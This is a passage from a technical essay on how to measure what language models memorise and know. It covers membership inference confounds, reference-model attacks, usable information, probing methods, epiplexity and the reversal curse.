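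In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) compare a model with reference models one token at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with labelled private details and found that most of the memorised tokens in the texts with the highest overall scores were not private. This is another reason to measure the loss on the tokens that state a fact.

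### Membership inference and its confounds

Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, not how many bits of it the model stored. The simplest method classifies a text as training data when the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Researchers usually judge a method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

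As the Wikipedia dataset described earlier showed, a high AUC is meaningless if the two sets of text also differ in date or style. Das and colleagues found the same flaw in a dataset of Project Gutenberg books. At a threshold that mislabelled 1% of the unseen books, checking for a few telltale words identified 55.1% of the training books, compared with 18.8% for the best published method that used a language model. On a dataset of scientific preprints, checking whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later was enough to tell the two sets apart. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences between the two sets in all six datasets it examined, which researchers had assembled after the models' release.

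The problem also affects speech models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that, on LibriSpeech recordings, an attack on a model reached an AUC of 0.938, while a classifier that used only the audio reached 0.998.

Removing duplicates can itself create a difference between the training set and the unseen set. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both are in the training set, removing duplicates leaves one. If both are in the unseen set, and the researcher checks that set for duplicates only against the training data, both remain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that word counts alone have reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on data cleaned this way. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

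Matching the two sets controls only for the properties the researcher thinks of. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-counting classifier then scored 0.50 on average, and the best of 18 methods reached 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the sets changed some scores by as much as 0.42. Shi and colleagues did not match the texts on how difficult they were for a model, so most of the 0.68 may still reflect a difference in difficulty.

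### Random assignment

A random split avoids these confounds. Developers often shuffle training data, so Wang and colleagues were able to obtain such a split without training new models. They took partly trained models and compared texts the models had already seen with texts that came later in the shuffled order. Word counts scored 0.505. On five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods was significantly better than chance, and the loss itself scored between 0.506 and 0.513.

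*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such results. A model that sees each text once among billions may retain little of it, and an "unseen" text often shares long passages with texts the model did see.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses reference models, unlike the methods that Wang and colleagues tested. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, each on a random half of a collection of web text, so about half the models had seen any given text. For each text, they compared the losses of the models that had seen it with the losses of those that had not, and checked which group the target model's loss resembled more.

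This method, called LiRA, reached AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 when it used 128 reference models per target and the target model had made a single pass over the data. It reached 0.797 on a model that had made ten passes. Many of its decisions about individual texts were close to arbitrary and could change with the random seed.

Detecting a text is also different from recovering it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. But Hayes and colleagues estimate that someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to write out even the most easily recovered of these. Conversely, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *MoPe*, recovered some training texts on which the model's loss was only average.

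The most direct measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order except for some documents they inserted. They had prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The reference was the developer's original model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

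Among the 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted only once, insertion lowered the loss by an average of 0.0221 nats (0.032 bits) per token, or almost 130 bits for a document of 4,000 tokens. In 85% of the pairs, the loss improved more on the inserted document than on its partner.

This is strong evidence that one exposure leaves information in a model, but it rarely identifies a particular document. The difference within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.045 bits per token, larger than the effect. Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that mislabelled 1% of unseen ones. If 0.2% of the candidates were training documents, more than 99% of the documents flagged at this threshold would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA's precision falls substantially when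 training texts are rare among the candidates and the model has not overfitted.

Testing a whole collection is much easier. The average effect was 0.71 times the standard deviation, so the mean of 13 pairs would typically be 2.6 standard errors above zero. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the collection at the 5% level. The number of pairs needed depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for single documents | Pairs needed |
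|---|---|---|
| None, using the loss alone | 0.519 | – |
| The model before the last stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original model, with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The first row agrees with a formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to their own models. The formula predicts that the loss alone cannot identify an average training text when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and OLMo 2 1B had trained on thousands. The other rows show that this limit applies to the loss when it is used without a reference model. But an outsider would find it hard to match the third row's result, because doing so requires the exact training data.

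Held-out documents were needed even with the best reference model. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from scientific preprints, and the new model became better at predicting preprints in general. Its loss on held-out preprints fell by 0.061 bits per token relative to the original model, almost twice the further reduction of 0.033 bits from insertion itself. A researcher who compared the two models only on the inserted preprints would have attributed both reductions to memorisation.

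Measuring only the finished model would also have wrongly suggested that it had forgotten nothing, because documents inserted early and late in training had almost the same effect by the end, about 0.026 bits per token. Banaei and colleagues measured the losses at 24 points during training. For documents inserted in the first sixth of the run, the effect peaked at 0.122 bits per token, and at most 21% of it survived. For those inserted in the last sixth, it peaked at 0.031 bits and 82% survived. The training procedure makes smaller changes to the weights as it goes on, so early documents left a larger trace that had longer to fade.

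## Separate the information a model can use from the information present

Mutual information includes everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. A loss comes from a model with limited computing power, which may be unable to use information that is present. Suppose someone intercepts an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, because trying every key would eventually reveal them. But a model that can't break the cipher predicts the plans no better with the message than without it, so its loss gap is zero.

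### The best loss within a family

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who may choose only from a given set of predictors. They call this set the predictive family, V. It could contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all networks with a certain architecture. Each predictor f outputs a probability distribution over Y, either from an input x or from no input at all, written ∅. Usable information is the fall in the best loss when the observer receives X:

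H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over all f in V

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, these are the ordinary entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

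The family must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can output some distribution, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. The observer can then ignore X, so usable information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

A single pretrained model doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can swap it for a version that ignores its context. Extra context can therefore raise its loss, as it did for some of the translation models described earlier, so its loss gap can be negative.

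### How computation creates usable information

Suppose A and B are two fair coin flips, and Y records whether they differ. The coins determine Y, so they share 1 bit of mutual information with it. A logistic classifier converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Given A and B, it gets its lowest average loss, 1 bit, by predicting 50% every time, so the usable information for logistic classifiers is zero. Now code heads as 1 and tails as 0, and give the classifier the product AB as a third input. Since Y equals A + B − 2AB, the classifier's loss can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Adding the product raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, even though A and B already determine the product.

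Computation on X can't increase its mutual information with Y. By the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any computation t, because an unlimited observer who has X could compute t(X) without help. A limited observer may be unable to, so being given t(X) can help. Xu and colleagues use decryption as an example. A text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the text's topic, but a language-processing model can predict the topic only from the decrypted text.

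The inequality still holds for computations that the family V can already perform. If applying t before any predictor in V gives another predictor in V, then t cannot raise the usable information. Other computations can raise it, so usable information fails, by design, Song and Ermon's second consistency test, which requires that processing add no information.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so the primes contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of difference with Rule 30, a simple rule that updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones according to its neighbours. Researchers believe it is easy to run forwards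 and hard to reverse. When a transformer was given the starting row and had to predict the row eight updates later, it reached the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the final one, its loss stayed above the entropy.

### Why a larger family can widen or narrow the gap

Adding predictors to a family cannot raise its best loss with X or its best loss without X, but the difference between the two can grow or shrink. In the two-coin example, adding predictors that can multiply their inputs lowers only the loss with X, so the difference grows.

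Usable information can shrink when the family of predictors grows, as the coin and witness from earlier sections show. Suppose every predictor in the family puts 90% on one side of the coin. The best loss is 1.737 bits without the witness's report and 0.469 bits with it, so the usable information is 1.268 bits, which is more than the coin's 1 bit of information. Adding a 50/50 predictor lowers the best loss without the report to 1 bit and leaves the best loss with the report unchanged, so the usable information falls to 0.531 bits.

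So usable information can exceed mutual information, even though *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the smaller of the two for any limited family. That holds if the family contains the true distribution of Y, which is easy to arrange when Y is one of a few labels. No feasible family contains the true distribution of natural text, so a loss gap on text can overstate the mutual information even if both models are the best in their family.

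### What a sample can establish

To estimate usable information, Xu and colleagues find the predictors in V with the lowest losses on N sampled pairs, with and without X, and subtract one loss from the other. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ this estimate is within

4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

of the true usable information. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks as 1/√N, like the other term. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors and bounded weights, on vectors of length 1 or less, the theorem gives an error of at most 0.59 bits from 10,000 pairs with 99% confidence, and at most 0.06 bits from a million.

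The upper limit that McAllester and Stratos proved doesn't apply to these estimates, because we only need the sample to estimate how well the predictors in one family do. The result therefore applies only to that family. Even if activations contain no usable information for linear classifiers, slightly more complex classifiers might extract all the information present.

The guarantee is also of little use for large neural networks. A network that can memorise random labels for the whole sample has a very high R, and the bound becomes too loose to mean anything. In practice, researchers train one network with the input and one without, and compare their losses on held-out data. *Data Checklist* describes this procedure and warns that training won't necessarily find the best predictor in the family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies usable information to language models, likewise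 has to assume that the trained model is the best one. Without this assumption,

measured gap = I_V(X → Y) + shortfall without X − shortfall with X

where each shortfall is the trained network's loss minus the best loss in the family. The measured gap can be too high or too low, just as it can when the target is mutual information.

Finzi and colleagues mention the alternative of defining the family as the models a given training procedure can reach. This shrinks the shortfalls by definition, but it makes the answer depend on details such as the learning rate.

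Even with these errors, the method can show which part of an input matters. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues applied it to a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For DistilGPT2, a small language model, the tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the labels. A hand-picked set of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits, so a model could do nearly as well on this dataset by spotting those words.

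### Mutual information and probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned about that property, because the probe might have learned the task itself from activations that only identify the word.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this worry rests on a false choice. They said the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property. A probe's loss gives a Barber–Agakov lower bound on this information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound, so they concluded that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train.

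Their second argument is that mutual information can't show what a representation adds to its input. If no two sentences produce the same activations, then the activations determine the sentence, just as the sentence determines the activations. By the data processing inequality, neither can contain more information about the property than the other, so they contain the same amount.

The assumption that no two sentences share activations now has strong support. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. If the initial weights are random, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations at their last token, both before training and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The researchers also compared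 about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no matches in any model they tested.

Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm tries possible tokens at the first position until the activations match, then moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. Those at the last position alone also determine the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes a problem with only one correct answer, where the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

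The theorem also covers untrained networks, so mutual information with activations can't serve as evidence of learning. Suppose each title in a list of books belongs to a single author. When a randomly initialised network processes a title, its activations determine the title, and the title determines the author. The mutual information between the activations and the author is therefore as high as it can be, even though the network has learned nothing.

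Even the measurements that Pimentel and colleagues made depended on what their probes could extract. They compared BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, where parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, they measured 0.16 bits more information about part of speech in BERT's activations than in fastText's vectors. In Basque, they measured 0.06 bits less. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT if its activations identify the word, because the word determines fastText's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the Basque result to the difficulty of training probes with limited data. They conclude that researchers should work out how to define and measure ease of extraction.

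### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. This control task has no grammar to discover, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

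On activations from ELMo, another 2018 language model, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe could learn almost any tagging of the words, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units left its accuracy on the real task almost unchanged and raised the selectivity to 16.6 points.

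Pimentel and colleagues object that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. By that standard it was the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

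Selectivity measures how much better a probe does on the real task than it could by memorising words, not how much information the activations contain. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the disagreement by showing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

Control tasks work best when they target a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help solve a task when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of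 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

### Description length and conditional probing

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn a property from a model's activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. They also account for the probe itself, either by encoding its weights or by encoding the labels while the probe learns from them. If the activations represent a property clearly, a simple probe can learn it from a few examples, so the code is short.

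In the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, a probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.5% accuracy and random tags with 91.9%. The code lengths were much further apart, at 85,000 and 470,000 bits. With the word vectors, the probe was less accurate on real tags than on random ones (93.7% compared with 96.3%), but the real tags still needed fewer bits, 163,000 compared with 267,000. Part of the difference in code length is unavoidable, since no probe can predict a word's random tag before seeing it.

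Voita and Titov got similar results from both ways of counting the bits needed to describe the probe, and the description lengths were stable across ten probe designs. Description length is a good measure of how easily a particular kind of probe can learn a property. But part of that length comes from learning, so it also depends on the number of examples, and a long description doesn't prove that the information is absent.

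Conditional probing, introduced earlier as a control for confounds, is the most direct answer to Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues accept their theorem but reject their starting point, concluding that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." They note that if someone replaced every sentence with a unique number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but would be much less useful. For a baseline B and a representation R, they measure

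I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

If B is the original sentence, the corresponding mutual information is always zero, because the sentence determines R. The usable information can still be positive, because the model may have done computation that the probe can't do. It measures that computation for the chosen family V. Choosing V is then a hypothesis about the form in which the model represents the property.

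Giving the word vectors to both probes can produce different results from subtracting the word vectors' score. When Hewitt and colleagues used subtraction on ELMo, they measured 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 bits in the second. When they gave the word vectors to both probes, they measured 0.22 bits in the first layer and 0.20 bits in the second. About half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information that the word vectors already supplied.

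Conditional probing is the best of these methods for supporting a claim about what a model's processing adds to its input, provided the researcher specifies the family of probes. A positive result shows that the probe can use the information, but not whether the model uses it when answering.

Comparing two models is easier, because some of the probe's contribution cancels out. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) removed increasing numbers of weights from several models and tested each version with probes of the same capacity. In most cases, the probes' scores fell as the models' losses rose, though scores for parts of speech fell less than those for more complex grammar. This supports a general link between low loss and accessible knowledge of grammar. But the strength of the link differed between grammatical properties, so a difference in loss doesn't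 show which properties changed.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Usable information limits the computation a predictor may perform, but not the effort needed to find the predictor. The best network in a family might be one that only unlimited training could produce. Finzi and colleagues put a single time limit T on everything. They look for the shortest complete description of a dataset X, which consists of a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by the data encoded with those probabilities:

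P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of −log₂ P(X), among programs that run within T

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The two parts of the shortest description define two measures:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of −log₂ P*(X)

Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A model is one way of writing the program P. The program may store a recipe for training the model instead of its weights, but then the training must also fit within the time limit.

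Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability and no program predicts them better. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three cell-updating rules with similar forms. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, which the models learned quickly, so both measures were low. Rule 30 had high time-bounded entropy but no measurable epiplexity, because the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of predictable and unpredictable behaviour, with moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity.

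A model's loss after training corresponds to time-bounded entropy, so it leaves out how much the model had to learn to reach that loss. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, and with enough computation, models trained on that version had both higher loss and higher epiplexity. They had also learned more that was useful for other tasks. After fine-tuning, they were about as good as the other models at chess puzzles and significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

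The area between the training loss curve and the final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate is not a bound, and it is usually several times higher than the estimate from their more rigorous method, which trains a second model on text sampled from the first. The two methods ranked datasets similarly. But epiplexity includes learned structure of every kind, so a high value doesn't show that a model has learned any particular fact.

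### A 128-bit key and a million bits

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no feasible algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers call an algorithm feasible if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. For a key of k bits and an output of n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly(output) ≤ n + c

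S_Poly(output) ≤ c + nε

where "Poly" stands for a feasible time limit, c is a constant, and ε is the tiny advantage that a feasible algorithm may have in telling the output from coin flips. The output therefore has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the key determines everything else.

This is because a good predictor would also be a good test for randomness. As the previous section showed, a truly random string has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a loss 10 or more bits below its length, whatever the predictor. If a feasible predictor often achieved such a loss on the generator's output, its loss could be used to distinguish the output from coin flips, and the generator would not be pseudorandom.

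Now suppose a 128-bit key generates a million bits. The theorem concerns keys of increasing length, so for one particular generator, the example assumes that nobody can break it. The losses, in bits, are approximately:

| Observer | Loss without the key | Loss with the key | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run the generator but can't search for the key | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Can't run the generator | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
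| Has unlimited computation | 128 | 0 | 128 |

The unlimited observer can run the generator on all 2¹²⁸ keys (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) and give each result the same probability, for a loss of 128 bits. Only this observer's loss gap equals the mutual information between the key and the output. The gap in the first row is about 7,800 times as large. In the formula for a text with and without context, the mutual information contributes 128 bits of that gap and KL(without) contributes the other 999,872. In the second row, the key still determines every bit of the output, but the losses don't show this.

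In a small experiment, Finzi and colleagues showed how searching for missing information becomes impractical. They applied Rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained models to predict the final row from the rest. The loss eventually fell to one bit per hidden cell, the same as for an observer with unlimited computation. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the models were checking every combination of hidden values.

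The key example also shows why the total loss gap on a text doesn't measure how much information a model has acquired. If the researcher scores another million bits of output from the same key, the gap doubles, although the model still has only the key and the generator. Similarly, a model that learns to multiply gets a lower loss on every product in the test text, so a longer test gives a larger total gap.

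Truly random text avoids this problem, because each stored bit helps to predict only one bit of the text. But researchers usually generate "random" text with software. JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The true entropy of such text is no greater than the length of the seed, however long the text is. If the generator is strong and the seed is secret, no feasible amount of training would let a model work out the seed, so researchers can still treat the text as random when they count how many bits the model has memorised.

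## Interpret a small or missing loss gap

The key of a pseudorandom generator determines every bit of its output, but knowing the key doesn't lower the loss of an observer that can't run the generator. The loss gap on ordinary text can also be close to zero even when the model has the information. The researcher may have averaged the gap over too many tokens, asked the wrong question, or relied on output probabilities when the information appears only in the activations. The model may also have learned to predict as if it lacked the information.

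### Averaging over many tokens

Suppose a model learns one fact from a 10,000-token document, and this lowers its loss on the document by 30 bits, about as many as an unpredictable nine-digit number contains. Averaged over the whole document, the gap is 0.003 bits per token. That is roughly half the standard deviation given earlier for the difference between two training runs with different seeds (0.0054 bits), so the average would not show that the model had learned the fact. If the fact takes up six tokens, the gap on those six averages 5 bits per token.

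Averaging can also hide a definite mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones, and proved that if such a model copies some endless string with complete confidence, it copies other strings wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. The experiments used a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. Suppose the string ending in 1 has 1,000 digits and the model gives 0 a probability of 99.9% at every position. The final 1 then has a loss of 9.97 bits, but the average loss is only 0.011 bits per digit.

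The remedy is to score only the tokens that carry the fact. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) demonstrates the difference with a test in which a model must find a number in a long document and repeat it in a set sentence. Perplexity on the number closely tracked how often the model was right, but perplexity on the rest of the sentence, which any model can predict from the question, hardly did.

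In ordinary text, nobody has marked the tokens that matter. To find them, Fang and colleagues calculate a separate loss gap for each token:

gain = log P(token | all preceding text) − log P(token | a short stretch of preceding text)

The method keeps tokens that have a large gain and that the model predicts well when it has the full text. In the number-finding test, this rule separated answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats (2.9 bits). Perplexity on the selected tokens correlated at −0.96 with models' scores on a set of long-document tasks, whereas ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them.

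To look for a particular fact, a researcher could adapt this method by scoring the text under a reference model, with and without a statement of the fact in its context, and keeping the tokens whose loss falls when the statement is included. The reference model should not be one of the models under comparison, because selecting the tokens on which a model happens to do well inflates its gap.

Scoring only a few tokens makes the result noisier. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the same measure and skips documents with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores were occasionally extreme. The rule for selecting tokens must also suit the claim. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied the long-document measure to short written reasoning, it performed worse than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations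 of 0.60 and 0.62 compared with 0.82.

### Asking in the wrong direction

Even on the right tokens, the gap depends on the text that precedes them. In the best-known example, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts, and after it in a second set. A third set gave each fact in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

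The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, could answer only in the order it had trained on. For facts that put the description first in training, it gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and zero in reverse.

Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities, which could have revealed a weaker effect. For facts written with the name first, they gave the models the description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. Statistical tests found no detectable loss gap, even though the same model could complete half the facts in the forward direction. A larger dataset and a different model family did not help. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the context.

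Despite this result, the weights may still contain information about which name goes with a description. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and a researcher can use Bayes' rule to identify the name from the description. This requires measuring the model's loss on the description after each of the 30 names. Suppose the loss is 20 bits lower after the right name than after any other. If the names were initially equally likely, the odds in favour of the right one are then 2²⁰ to 29, or about 36,000 to 1. Someone who knew only the list of names would need 4.9 bits to identify the right one, and these losses supply nearly all of them.

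In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) got a model to do something similar in writing. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the celebrity data, but it could not answer reverse questions even in 16 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. When asked for the free-diver who swam with a Kraken, the trained model recalled celebrities one by one, along with what each was known for, and rejected more than fifteen who didn't fit. The training raised accuracy well above chance, but it stayed far below what the model achieved with the facts in its context, because the model's checks were unreliable and it sometimes failed to recall the right name.

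Later work disagrees about what the models lack. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the problem is recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions followed the order of the source text and 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models.

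Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice result doesn't establish their conclusion that the models have learned the association in both directions, since a model that sees the candidate names can check each one in the forward direction. Wikipedia facts also tend to appear elsewhere on the web, sometimes in the opposite order, so the models may have learned some of the reverse statements directly.

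Experiments that control the training data suggest that models have to learn the reverse direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On the celebrity data, one such model answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, but accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the name. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were also far apart, as if the model had stored two entries, although the researchers could not rule out a complicated link between them.

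Two other results support this. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained only on forward statements has no preference for the right answer in reverse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that also training on text with its word order reversed, but names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reverse questions.

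The most plausible reading is that ordinary training stores the forward link, which a model can use to check a name but not to produce one. A researcher who finds no gap should therefore score the fact in both the training text's order and the reverse, with and without candidate answers.

### Information missing from the output probabilities

The study by Gekhman and colleagues described in the first section provides the most thorough evidence that activations can contain a fact missing from the output probabilities. Its questions covered marriages, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all released in 2024.

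For each question, Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the model's sampled answers if it was missing. A model's knowledge of the fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, was then

K = fraction of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

They compared four scores. Two were the probability of the answer, with and without an adjustment for its length. For the third, they showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of a "yes" response. The fourth was the output of a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and a candidate answer.

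One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the answer's probability got three pairs right, ranking by the model's judgment of the answers got five, and ranking by the probe got all eight.

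The probe had the highest average K for every model and relation. The gaps reported earlier compare the probe with the best score based on output probabilities, which always came from asking the model to judge the answer. Llama had the smallest gap because its judgements were good. Its loss on the answers would have understated its knowledge by much more than this gap, and asking it to judge those answers would have recovered most of the difference without a probe.

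In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe put a true answer first even though it was never sampled. That share falls to 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires a probability below 1% and a perfect ranking. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

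A probe can show what information a model has acquired only if the probe didn't learn the facts from its own training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on a separate set of 2,000 questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, so the probe could not answer test questions by memorising who married whom. They trained it on questions the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one, so that it would learn to distinguish the two and not just detect whether the model had information about the subject.

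Using separate questions for training and testing doesn't stop a probe from learning rules of thumb that work across questions. It might learn, for example, that spouses often have names from the same language, and apply this to people the model knows nothing about. It might also learn to recognise a style of answer. The correct answers in the training set all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from a model at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. A probe that favoured the dataset's wording would have an advantage when the researchers added the true answer by hand.

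One check is to train a probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) did this for three models of similar size. Across all questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. On factual questions where the models disagreed, its own activations were about 5% better. So a probe can detect something specific to the model, but much of its success may come from properties of the question that any good model represents. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that false answers based on strong associations produce activations much like those for true answers.

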